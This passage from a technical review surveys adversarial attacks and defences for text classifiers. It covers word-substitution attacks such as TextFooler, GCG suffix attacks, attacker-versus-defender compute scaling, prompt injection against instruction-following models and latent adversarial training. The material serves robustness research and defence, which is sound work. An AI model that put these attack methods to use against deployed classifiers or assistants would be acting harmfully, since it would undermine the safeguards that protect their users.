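| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy in five of the six columns. It classified 51.5% of AG News texts correctly under TextFooler, compared with 31.6% for the original FreeLB and 19.1% for undefended BERT. It also raised accuracy on unaltered texts, from 94.5% to 95.1% on AG News and from 92.1% to 93.2% on IMDB, whereas training on TextGrad had lowered it.

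Under BERT-Attack on AG News, FreeLB++ ranked seventh of the eleven defences. RanMASK ranked first, with 49.5%, and the original FreeLB scored slightly higher than FreeLB++. An attacker who can choose among the three attacks would use BERT-Attack against FreeLB++, so the robust accuracy of FreeLB++ on AG News is at most 41.8%. The corresponding bound for augmentation is 38.6%. The two bounds are three points apart, whereas the gap under TextFooler alone was thirteen points.

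Li and colleagues write that FreeLB++ wins on IMDB "by a large margin under all attackers". Its lead over SAFER is 5.8 points under TextFooler, 2.9 under TextBugger and 1.4 under BERT-Attack. With 1,000 texts, the two smaller leads could be due to chance.

The nine forms of adversarial training range from 24.8% to 51.5% under TextFooler on AG News, and both randomised defences fall inside that range. Whether a developer used adversarial training is therefore a poor guide to how well the classifier will resist attacks, and the particular method matters more.

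### Changing one setting at a time

Li and colleagues then varied some of the settings to see how much of the failure those settings explained. These figures are accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack.

| Defence | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Limit on the shift raised from 0.01 to 0.1 | 21.8% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | Limit on the shift raised from 0.01 to 1 | 30.5% | 45.8% |
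| DNE | Uses the attacker's synonyms | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| ASCC | Uses the attacker's synonyms | 28.2% | 39.0% |
| SAFER | Uses the attacker's synonyms | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| SAFER | Copies vote instead of adding up scores | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, hiding 5% of words | Copies vote instead of adding up scores | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, hiding 90% of words | Copies vote instead of adding up scores | 37.9% | 47.9% |

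PGD came last of the eleven defences in this column with the settings from its original paper, but it would have come second with a limit of 0.1. The higher limit also raised its accuracy under BERT-Attack from 31.5% to 45.1%, without reducing its accuracy on unaltered texts. A higher limit did not help FreeLB against BERT-Attack, which may explain why FreeLB++ does poorly in that column.

Raising the limit from 0.1 to 1 added less than two points for PGD, and removing it altogether changed nothing further. A shift that grows by at most α at each step has a length after t steps of at most

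$$\|\delta_t\|\;\le\;\|\delta_1\|+(t-1)\,\alpha$$

Above this value, the limit ε never takes effect, and the number of steps determines how far training can search. FreeLB++ removes the limit from FreeLB and uses more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Accuracy on unaltered texts was highest with 5 steps, and FreeLB++ was hardest to attack with 30. Beyond 30 steps, accuracy fell on both unaltered and attacked texts. Li and colleagues suspect that the shifted embeddings then no longer resemble the original text, so the model learns from examples unlike any it will have to classify.

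The synonym experiment tests whether the defence failed because training covered the wrong words. DNE gained 16 points when it could train on the attacker's synonyms, so the mismatch explained part of its failure. But TextFooler still succeeded on 54.0% of the texts it attacked, and unfamiliar words cannot easily explain those successes. They suggest that training approximated the worst case poorly, or that what the model learned from its training texts did not generalise to new ones. Li and colleagues recommend that defenders report results without access to the attacker's synonym list, because developers cannot control which synonyms an attacker will use.

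Voting produced the largest but least convincing gain. On AG News, SAFER classifies 100 altered copies of each text. If it adds up their scores, replacing one word changes the total slightly, so TextFooler can identify the most effective replacement. If it takes a vote instead, all 100 copies may still get the same label after the replacement, so the reported result doesn't change and TextFooler moves on from that word. Li and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy under attack from 31.8% to 78.6% to this harder search. The effect is much like gradient masking, and SAFER's accuracy on unaltered texts was 94.3% with both methods.

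RanMASK fits the same explanation. When it hides only 5% of the words, its copies of a text are nearly identical and their predictions nearly always agree, so the attacker learns almost nothing from the votes. When it hides 90%, the predictions disagree more often, the vote count still changes, and voting adds only ten points. Li and colleagues consider it unfair to compare voting defences with others until somebody publishes an effective attack on voting, and they made every ensemble in their main table add up scores instead.

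These experiments weaken any argument that rests on the defeat of a single recipe. The PGD result of 24.8% would have looked like a failure of adversarial training, but changing one number removed much of that failure. Some evidence against the method remains, though. TextFooler, a 2019 attack that took no account of the defence, still succeeded on nearly half of the AG News texts against the best recipe in the benchmark, under limits that mostly favoured the defender. Removing the limit on the shift also didn't protect PGD or FreeLB against TextGrad.

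### A benchmark where adversarial training ranks low

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, object that the 2021 benchmark covered only two data sets and none of the defences published since. Their benchmark has six data sets, including ones for paraphrase detection, inference between sentences and multiple-choice questions that need common sense. It also adds the newer base models RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, a 2024 model built to produce text embeddings. They left out defences that need a synonym list and attacked each full test set with TextFooler and TextBugger.

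Three of the defences are forms of adversarial training on embeddings: PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT. The rest discourage overconfidence. Flooding-X stops the training loss from falling below a set level. Label smoothing trains the model towards, for example, 90% confidence in the right label instead of 100%, and an adversarial variant spreads the remainder in the worst possible way. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by 10 during training, before converting them to probabilities. The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on four of the data sets.

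| Training | SST-2 (sentiment) | MR (sentiment) | MRPC (paraphrase) | SciTail (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.6% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 44.5% |
| PGD | 8.7% | 12.9% | 9.9% | 50.2% |
| FreeLB | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 47.0% |
| TAVAT | 10.7% | 8.3% | 8.7% | 52.2% |
| Flooding-X | 11.6% | 5.4% | 7.5% | 49.6% |
| Label smoothing | 12.3% | 13.6% | 6.3% | 48.0% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.5% | 11.1% | 6.0% | 50.8% |
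| Temperature scaling | 41.6% | 35.3% | 41.6% | 52.0% |
| Temperature scaling, adjusted by text | 43.3% | 38.1% | 42.5% | 54.5% |

Adversarial training takes the last three places on SST-2 and trails temperature scaling by a wide margin on three of the four data sets. With stronger base models, even its small gains often disappear. DeBERTa scored 8.7% on SST-2 with PGD and 8.6% without a defence, and on MR it scored 5.4% with PGD and 9.9% without. Training RoBERTa on SST-2 took 6.3 times as long with PGD as ordinary training did, and about a tenth longer with temperature scaling.

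Wang and Lin did not include FreeLB++. For PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, they used the default settings of the software that Li and colleagues released. Those settings take five steps of 0.03 from a starting shift of 0.05, with a limit of 1. The shift can't exceed about 0.2, so the limit never takes effect. Thirty steps of the same size could reach 0.95. The benchmark therefore shows that training with a short search produces a weak defence on these tasks, but not how well a longer search would work.

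The short search probably isn't the whole explanation, because PGD had done well on AG News with a limit of only 0.1. The attacks and the data also differ. By default, TextFooler can change any share of the words, whereas Li and colleagues allowed changes to at most 30%. Film-review sentences have few words that express the reviewer's judgement. Hou and colleagues, who capped the edits, found a larger gain from FreeLB on SST-2 than Wang and Lin did, but it was still far smaller than the gain on AG News.

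The winning defence's result is also open to doubt. If the classifier runs without the division after training, replacing a word may barely move its probabilities, as with defensive distillation. Wang and Lin argue the opposite, that the method softens predictions and so removes an "illusion of robustness" found in overconfident models. But TextFooler and TextBugger choose edits by how the classifier's score changes, so when they fail, the model may make fewer errors or its scores may just be less useful for choosing edits. On SST-2, temperature scaling raised TextBugger's average number of queries against BGE-M3 from 43 to 105, which fits either explanation. Rescaling the probabilities before the attack would help to decide between them.

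Wang and Lin's adjusted version of temperature scaling gives some idea of how noisy the figures are. It sets the temperature to 10 plus half the entropy of the prediction, a measure of the model's uncertainty. With two labels, that entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. This makes the method nearly the same as the unadjusted version, yet on MRPC with RoBERTa their accuracy under TextFooler differs by four points. Many of the differences between adversarial training and ordinary training are no bigger than that.

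In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran a wider comparison of nine existing defences and their own, PURE, on six data sets. The two papers share two authors and some identical results, so they are not independent evidence. PURE finds the direction in which a text's word vectors vary most, removes it from the last layer, and trains the model in the ordinary way. Averaged over three attacks, PURE lost the smallest share of its accuracy on all six data sets. On four of them, the runner-up was a form of adversarial training (TAVAT twice, PGD once and DNE once).

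PURE computes that direction with a randomised approximation, and much of its advantage depends on the randomness. On MRPC, accuracy under TextFooler was 17.2% with the approximation, 3.9% with an exact calculation and 2.3% for undefended BERT. On SST-2, the exact version kept more of the gain, with accuracy of 24.5% compared with 30.4% for the approximation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unpredictability makes effective attacks harder to construct. Athalye and colleagues had beaten randomised image defences by averaging over many random draws, which TextFooler doesn't do.

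SAFER's results show that a defence's ranking on one data set predicts little about its ranking on another. On IMDB in 2021, SAFER came second, with 39.5% accuracy under TextFooler compared with 10.3% for ordinary BERT. On SST-2 in this comparison, it scored 7.6% compared with BERT's 6.3%.

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), a study of classifiers that detect machine-written text, found an even wider spread among adversarial training methods. The A2T attack succeeded on 45.5% of texts against an undefended detector. Adversarial training with TAVAT raised this rate to 54.6%, the worst result of any defence tested, while the paper's own adversarial training method, GREATER-D, lowered it to 5.1%, the best. In all four comparisons, the researchers' own method performed best, which is a reason to trust the winning margins less than the spread among the other defences.

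### Classifiers built on current language models

The base models in these benchmarks are mostly encoders, which turn a text into numbers for a classifier to use. Developers can now also prompt a general-purpose language model for the label, or fine-tune one to produce it. Wang and Lin left such models out because Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Phi-3 (3.8 billion) were less accurate than BERT on unaltered texts in their preliminary tests. They argue that high accuracy under attack would mean little if the model was inaccurate even without an attack.

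Models that follow instructions have a weakness that BERT lacks, because an attacker can write a command into the text. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) measured this on sentiment classification with a few worked examples in the prompt. Under attack, GPT-4o labelled 88.4% of texts correctly, but the newer GPT-5 labelled only 49.4% correctly. The paper's defence replaces the usual labels with substitutes. One group of four substitute pairs raised GPT-5's average accuracy to 58.0%, and another group lowered it to 23.3%. These results show that a newer model isn't necessarily a more robust classifier, but they don't involve adversarial training or word substitution.

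Ordinary rewording can fool prompted models too. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models to write natural-sounding adversarial texts against GPT-4o and Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) on four sensitive classification tasks, and reports that the texts also fool models the attack never queried. Charmer also succeeds against Llama 2-Chat by changing a few characters.

Wang and colleagues made the closest comparison with the older experiments. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion parameters, on SST-2, which removed the problem of poor initial accuracy.

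| Undefended model | Unaltered texts | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 92.1% | 6.3% | 30.4% | 13.8% |
| DeBERTa-large | 96.5% | 9.9% | 48.2% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.5% | 5.7% | 34.7% | 16.9% |

None of the thirteen undefended models that Wang and colleagues tested kept more than 13% accuracy under TextFooler. Qwen2.5 was about as easy to fool as BERT, a model from 2018. As in the older pattern, undefended models are still easy to fool, at least those with under a billion parameters.

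PURE helped the newer model, Qwen2.5, much less than it helped BERT. It raised accuracy under TextFooler by 3 points on Qwen2.5 and by 24 on BERT. Wang and colleagues think that Qwen2.5 spreads its information over more directions, so removing one has less effect. Removing three brought Qwen2.5's accuracy to 13.2%, still less than half of BERT's accuracy with PURE. They tested Qwen2.5 only with and without PURE, so their results don't show whether adversarial training is also less effective on it.

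Tamber and colleagues adversarially trained newer models, namely rerankers built on Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters) and reward models built on Llama 3.2 (3 billion). These models score text rather than classify it, but the results fit the older pattern, in which adversarial training gives partial protection that carries over unevenly to other attacks.

They also trained each model at several strengths and checked whether stronger training forced the attacker to make more edits. A rank correlation of 1 would mean it always did. For reward models facing simple manipulations, the correlation was 0.91 with training on gradient-guided word replacements and only 0.40 with training on PGD shifts of the embeddings. That reverses the 2021 ranking, in which FreeLB++ beat training on altered texts. But their PGD took a single step, and Li and colleagues had needed 10 to 30 for their best results, so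 the settings may again have determined the outcome.

Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation this kind of training requires for large models. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) studies classifiers built on language models and perturbs values inside the network instead of the word embeddings. Its method trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters, and computes the attack on a reduced copy of the model that keeps only the most important neurons. The paper reports a better balance of robustness and computation, which matters because Li and colleagues got their best results from longer searches, which take more computation.

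A chatbot trained with a reward model learns to write whatever scores highly, including bad answers that the reward model overrates. Tamber and colleagues also tested their reward models against this behaviour, which none of the training attacks imitated. They trained one 8-billion-parameter chatbot with an ordinary reward model and others with adversarially trained ones, then had another language model compare the answers. The chatbots with adversarially trained reward models won about 46% of the comparisons and lost between 39% and 43%, with the rest tied. This advantage is small but statistically significant, and these chatbots also stayed closer to their original behaviour during training.

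## Experiments that vary the effort of attacker and defender

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied the effort of both attacker and defender, measuring it in compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer carries out. A benchmark that attacks every classifier with the same effort can't show how quickly a defence would fail under a longer search. Their experiments are the most direct test of the reply that a successful attack was stronger than any defence could be expected to withstand.

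*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for attacking language models, measures effort in queries and elapsed time as well as compute. It argues that such measures are more useful than limits on the size of an edit, because real attackers can usually write almost anything they like. A cap on queries doesn't restrain an attacker who has a copy of the model, so the limit that matters there is compute.

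### Ten added tokens

Howe and colleagues made classifiers from two families of language models. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, and those built on the newer Qwen2.5 had between 0.5 and 14 billion. Each classifier learned one of six tasks from 20,000 labelled texts. Four of the tasks were detecting spam emails, judging whether IMDB reviews were positive, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, and picking the more harmless of two. The other two were artificial tasks in which the classifier checked whether two passwords matched or decided which of two words was longer.

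All three attacks add tokens to the end of the text without changing the original. RandomToken tries new sets of ten random tokens until the label flips or the budget runs out. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) also adds ten tokens. In each iteration, it uses the model's gradients to shortlist promising single-token changes, tests 128 of them and keeps the best. BEAST builds a 25-token ending one token at a time, keeping the seven most damaging partial endings at each step.

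The text added by the attacks looks like gibberish. In one example, an automated work email about a failed download is followed by "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched" and a few more words. Such endings rarely change the true label. In the two artificial tasks, the prompt includes an instruction to ignore whatever follows. For the other four tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a sample of attacked texts by hand.

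This design separates two explanations that the word-substitution experiments did not. GCG searches the same set of ten-token endings in training and in testing, about 10^47 of them with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If a GCG attack that runs longer beats a model trained on a shorter one, the reason can't be that training left out some kind of edit.

### More compute for the attacker

Before any adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes harder to attack. Ten iterations of GCG fooled the smallest Pythia classifier on almost all IMDB reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, however, the attack was more successful against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and size made no difference on the task of comparing word lengths. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help on harmlessness but not on spam.

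Extra compute helped the attacker much more reliably. Howe and colleagues describe the relation with a straight line:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\,\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

Here ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the attacker's compute, and a and b depend on the model and the task. Each doubling of compute multiplies the odds of success by 2^a. Suppose a is 1 and an attack succeeds on 10% of texts, or odds of 1 to 9. Twice the compute raises the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%, and ten times the compute raises them to 10 to 9, or 53%. On a line like this, the success rate approaches 100% as compute grows, though the line describes only the range of effort the researchers tested.

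### Two hundred new examples a round

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially, in rounds. In each round, they first ran GCG attacks on 200 training texts against the current model and added the attacked texts to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from this pool and the original training data, at most 800 of them attacked. Once the pool was large enough to choose from, they favoured attacked texts that were recent or that the model still handled poorly. They also strengthened the attack from 8 iterations to 64 over the course of training, because the model in later rounds resisted the short attack so well that the attack produced few useful examples.

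After five rounds of training, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Further training brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed level or rose, whereas BERT's error rate on unaltered film reviews almost tripled when Hou and colleagues trained it on TextGrad. GCG adds text to the end and leaves every original word in place, which may make its changes easier to learn to ignore.

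The protection from GCG training also held against attacks of 128 iterations, twice as many as in the longest training attack. BERT trained on TextFooler did much worse against BBA, a different algorithm that searches the same candidate words. The comparison somewhat favors GCG training, because a longer run of the same algorithm differs less from the training attacks than a new algorithm does.

But success rates rose smoothly again when the attacker used more compute. On the spam task, Howe and colleagues gave Pythia models adversarial training that used 0.001% of the compute spent on pretraining, the initial training on general text. This cut the success rate of attacks that used a millionth of the pretraining compute from about half to less than 10%. With larger attacks, the success rate rose part of the way back. Adversarial training had increased the compute needed to cause an error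 but had not removed all the errors, so the success rate below 5% holds only for a given number of iterations.

The attack therefore did succeed here because it was stronger, but a claim of worst-case robustness still fails. The result suggests a more useful claim about how much effort a successful attack requires. Whether that effort is high enough depends partly on how it grows as the developer trains for longer.

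### When both sides double their compute

To measure this growth, Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of texts. They plotted it against the compute spent on adversarial training, including the search for training examples, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. If the points lie on a line of slope s, then

$$A\propto D^{\,s}$$

where A is the attacker's compute for one text and D is the developer's compute for the whole of adversarial training. With a slope of 1, the attack success rate stays at 2% when both sides double their compute. On the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every size of Pythia model, so the attacker gained.

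Suppose the slope is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. When the developer doubles D, the attacker needs √2, or about 1.41, times as much compute to keep succeeding on 2% of texts. An attacker who also doubles their compute has 41% more than they need. After ten doublings, each side uses 1,024 times as much compute as it did at first, but the attacker needs only 32 times as much to stay at 2% and so has 32 times the necessary amount. If the odds of success rise in proportion to compute (a = 1 in the earlier formula), they increase from 1:49 to 32:49, and the success rate reaches about 40%. To make attacks require ten times as much compute, a developer would have to use a hundred times as much for training.

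The slope describes how the attacker's and defender's compute grow relative to each other, but not which is larger. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024), one of the researchers on the project, said that defence takes orders of magnitude more compute than attack. He was more hopeful about the slope then, saying that a developer could double the compute an attacker needs by doubling adversarial training. The later version of the paper reports slopes below 1, which are less favourable to the defender.

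But D covers a defence against everyone, while A covers an attack on a single text. If training cost as much as a million attacks, a spammer who optimised a separate ending for each of ten million messages would spend ten times as much as the developer. At a success rate of 2%, the spammer would also need about fifty attempts for each message that got through. A universal trigger would remove much of this disadvantage, because the result of one search could be used on many texts.

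Adversarial training may be sufficient even if the slope is below 1. Such a slope means that a developer who doubles their budget each time the attacker does will fall behind. A large email provider may not need to keep pace, since it can spend far more than most spammers. The same training could be inadequate against an attacker with comparable resources.

The measurements behind the slope are fairly rough. Howe and colleagues tested on 500 texts, so a 2% attack success rate is about ten texts, and they interpolated between numbers of iterations to find when an attack reached that rate. They estimated compute from model size and the number of passes through the model. A software error also made them undercount attack compute for the 11.6-billion-parameter model on spam. In their comparison of attacks on models without adversarial training, they rescaled that model's figures to use the same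 share of pretraining compute as the other sizes. They based this correction on how compute should scale and did not measure the compute again.

### A possible advantage for larger models

In the plots of attack and training compute, larger models lie closer to the region where an attack takes more compute than the defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, the defender would eventually have the advantage.

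*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026), a reanalysis of their data, helps explain how that could happen. It estimates how much adversarial training a model needs before 128 iterations of GCG succeed on at most 10% of texts, while accuracy on unaltered texts stays within two percentage points of its starting value. The number of training examples needed falls as N^(−0.42), where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large needs only about 38% as many examples.

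Each of those examples takes more compute with a larger model, because the developer has to run the model to make the example and learn from it. On IMDB, the total compute needed for the defence grows as about N^0.35 in the reanalysis, where N is model size, so a tenfold larger model needs roughly 2.2 times as much. The attacker's 128 iterations need about ten times as much, so at the same success rate, the attack takes more compute relative to the defence. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only seven model sizes, but even the wider of the two intervals given for the exponent (−0.02 to 0.68) stays below 1, the value at which compute for attack and defence would grow at the same rate.

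This advantage comes from replacing the classifier with a larger one. For a classifier of fixed size, the slope still favours the attacker. The owner of a spam filter would also have to run the larger model on every incoming message, and the plots leave out that extra computation. These data don't show whether the trend continues beyond 11.6 billion parameters. The reanalysis uses the same training runs as the original study, so it isn't an independent replication.

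Gleave doubted that increasing model size would change the balance between attacker and defender, arguing that larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit. His argument applies more to a general-purpose chatbot than to a spam filter, because an attacker gains the same from getting a message through whatever model the filter uses.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also found that larger models take more compute to attack, this time in models that write free text. Breaching larger Qwen2.5 models took 20 times as much compute as breaching smaller ones with GCG, and 2.8 times as much with a different attack. Part of the increase comes from running a larger model at each step of the attack. Success rates were similar across sizes, so an attacker with enough compute can still succeed against the larger models.

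The same study also found that when attackers optimised an ending on one model and used it against another, success rose quickly with more compute and then levelled off. An attacker who can neither copy the classifier nor query it freely may therefore be unable to achieve the smooth gains that Howe and colleagues measured.

### Different attacks and different positions

Training on GCG also protected Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of every size against BEAST, and the protection was still growing when training ended. BEAST was the weaker attack in these tests, partly because Howe and colleagues had reduced its settings to make it run faster.

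Training on a weak attack gave much less protection against a strong one. Training on RandomToken lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models simply learn from random endings that a text may end strangely, while larger models need harder examples. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, no model trained on RandomToken reached the 10% target under GCG, regardless of size.

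Howe and colleagues then moved the ten tokens from the end of the text to earlier positions. When GCG inserted them 90% of the way through a spam-task text, the larger Pythia models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. The slope of attack compute against training compute was even worse for the defender than when the tokens came at the end. When GCG put the tokens at the start, no model reliably resisted the attack. Howe and colleagues ran this last test on only one set of training runs, because changing the start of a text forces the model to reprocess everything after it.

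Attack results on undefended models help show how serious these failures are. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* gives figures for an undefended Pythia classifier with 1.4 billion parameters on IMDB. A short GCG attack succeeded on 97% of reviews when it added tokens at the end, 58% when it inserted them near the end, and 26% when it put them at the start. The classifier predicts from the last token of the text, so tokens at the start influence the prediction less directly. An attacker would naturally try the end first, but the start may become the better target once a developer has trained the model to resist attacks at the end.

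These failures at new positions resemble the failures on typos after training on synonyms. They are evidence against the choice of training examples, and a developer could respond by placing tokens at all three positions during training. Howe and colleagues didn't try this, so their results don't show how much protecting one position would reduce protection at the others.

Protection may extend more easily to longer endings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental work by Fu and colleagues (2025), who found that training on endings of one length protects against endings whose length grows with the square of the training length. If training on endings of ten tokens were enough to resist endings of a hundred, training on twenty would protect against four hundred. That work concerns language models in general, where the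 usual attack is a jailbreak.

Every attack in the experiments by Howe and colleagues adds tokens. Synonym replacements and misspellings change the original text instead, and protection against them might grow faster or slower with training compute, so the slopes can't be assumed to hold for TextFooler or Charmer.

### Cheaper training examples

Most of the developer's compute in this kind of training goes into finding adversarial examples. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training*, the researchers repeated the method of Howe and colleagues on three models, and learning from the examples took less than 3% of the compute, while the search for them took the rest. If a search that used less compute gave the same protection, the developer's total compute could fall sharply, and Howe and colleagues say that this might change the slope in the defender's favour.

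One candidate is latent adversarial training. The developer runs a text partway through the network, uses PGD to shift the values at a middle layer, and trains the model to give the right label anyway. Because those values are continuous, the developer doesn't need to test hundreds of tokens. The table compares GCG's success rates after the two kinds of training.

| Task and model | No defence | Trained on GCG texts | Latent adversarial training |
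|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 97% | 58% | 2% |
| IMDB, Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 99% | 35% | 10% |
| IMDB, Pythia (1.4 billion) | 97% | 19% | 14% |
| Spam, Pythia (1.4 billion) | 96% | 11% | 29% |
| Matching passwords, Pythia (1.4 billion) | 92% | 4% | 88% |

The results for training on GCG texts come from another research group and partly support the gains that Howe and colleagues reported. After four rounds of this training, attacks on Pythia succeeded less than 20% of the time on all three tasks. However, the test was much easier because it used only ten iterations of GCG, while Howe and colleagues used up to 128.

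Llama 3.1 gained the least from GCG texts, although it was the largest model. This fits poorly with the hope that larger models benefit more, but it is only one comparison across different model families. The researchers had also trained Llama more gently than the others to keep its accuracy on unaltered texts from collapsing, and they say more rounds might have helped.

On IMDB, latent training did at least as well as training on GCG texts for all three models, and each step took between 1/22 and 1/5 of the compute. The saving over a whole training run also depends on the number of steps. The researchers tried several settings for latent training and reported the best. They attacked only 100 texts per test, so the five-point gap for Pythia could easily be chance, but the 56-point gap for Llama could not.

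Latent training hardly worked on passwords. The researchers point out that the password prompts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so the ten added tokens make up a large part of the text. They suspect that shifts at a middle layer imitate such a large change poorly. FreeLB and PGD had a similar difficulty with synonyms.

Theory suggests that training on continuous shifts gives some protection. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies a simplified language model that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. It proves an upper bound on the model's error under attacks that add examples to the end of the prompt, and the bound falls as training allows larger shifts of the embeddings. Li and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they raised the limit on PGD's shifts, though protection in their experiments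 eventually stopped improving. A proof about linear models can't show how large a shift is best for a real classifier.

Experiments on chatbots have produced conflicting results on how well training on shifted embeddings works. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work by Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), in which this method considerably improved resistance to text attacks with orders of magnitude less compute. It also describes MixAT, a later method that trains on both shifted embeddings and text attacks.

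*SecPO* (2026) reports the opposite for prompt injection. It tested six ways of adding embedding shifts while training Llama 3.1 to ignore instructions planted in its input. Injections then succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of attack texts. *SecPO* went back to generating new text attacks during training, and after about 30 steps its search rarely found an injection that worked. The six trials cover one model and one training objective, and success rates were already so low that there was little room to reduce them.

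These studies did not test whether training that takes less compute would change the balance between attacker and defender that Howe and colleagues measured. The comparison on IMDB, spam and passwords used ten GCG iterations against every model. To estimate how the attack length needed changes with the amount of latent training, researchers would have to vary that amount and, for each setting, lengthen the attack until it succeeded on 2% of texts.

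## Human judgements of whether the attacks are valid

GCG adds nonsense to the end of a review and leaves the original text intact, so few people would claim that it changes the review's sentiment. Replacing words is more likely to change it. TextFooler once turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT changed its label from positive to negative, as many human readers would. If most successful attacks resemble this one, the classifier's new label is usually reasonable for the altered text, and the attacks are poor evidence that adversarial training is insufficient.

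Estimates of the share of successful attacks that are invalid vary widely. For TextFooler alone, they range from 7% to about 96%, mainly because researchers asked readers to judge different things.

### Four constraints and a stricter TextFooler

The motorbike example comes from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which defines a successful attack as one that fools the model and meets up to four constraints. The paper illustrates these with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the one on grammar. A third constraint limits how many characters may change, which rules out heavy misspelling. The fourth requires that readers not suspect tampering, as they might if they found "gonna" in a sonnet. Which constraints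 apply depends on the attacker. For example, people who download a pirated document don't care if someone has visibly altered it to get past a filter.

Morris and colleagues asked readers to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that an attack's changes had preserved the meaning, and required an average of 4 ("Agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found that half of TextFooler's texts had more errors than the originals. Readers shown a mixture of real and altered film-review sentences told them apart with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

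They then built a stricter version of TextFooler, with thresholds chosen from readers' ratings. The original accepts a substitute if its embedding has a similarity of at least 0.5 to that of the word it replaces, where 1 is a perfect match. The strict version requires at least 0.9 for the word and 0.98 for the sentence, and rejects any change that adds a grammatical error. They used both versions to attack ordinary BERT models.

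| Data set | Success, original TextFooler | Success, strict version | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI (inference between sentences) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

The limit on word similarity matters most. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit, attack success on IMDB rose from 13.9% to 87.1%. Removing only the sentence limit raised it to 45.0%, and removing only the grammar check hardly changed it.

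A weak search doesn't seem to explain the low success rates. On MR, under the same strict limits, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of texts, only slightly more than the greedy search's 10.6%, although it used about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27. But the limits exclude many good substitutes, because readers often accept words that score well below 0.9. The success rates of 5% to 15% therefore apply only to a narrow set of perturbations, and more texts may have valid adversarial examples outside it. A2T, whose limits lie between those of the two versions of TextFooler, fooled ordinary BERT on 42.9% of IMDB reviews.

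Morris and colleagues found that the simplest form of adversarial training did not make BERT significantly harder to attack, whether they used TextFooler's examples or the better ones from its strict version. From the 9,595 training sentences in MR, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the strict version only 825. They added each set to the training data and retrained BERT, averaging over five runs. This is weak evidence against adversarial training, since they made all the examples offline and the strict version produced so few.

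### From single substitutions to whole attacks

The 96% estimate comes from *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), which tested four attacks on BERT models trained on AG News and Yelp. For each attack, readers saw 100 substitutions in short text fragments, with the changed word highlighted, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. A substitution counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("Somewhat Agree"). By that standard, 24% of TextFooler's substitutions were valid, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

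Nobody rated the complete attacked texts. Hauser and colleagues calculated the share of valid attacks from the ratings of single words:

$$P(\text{valid attack})\approx\sum_{i}P(i)\,p^{\,i}$$

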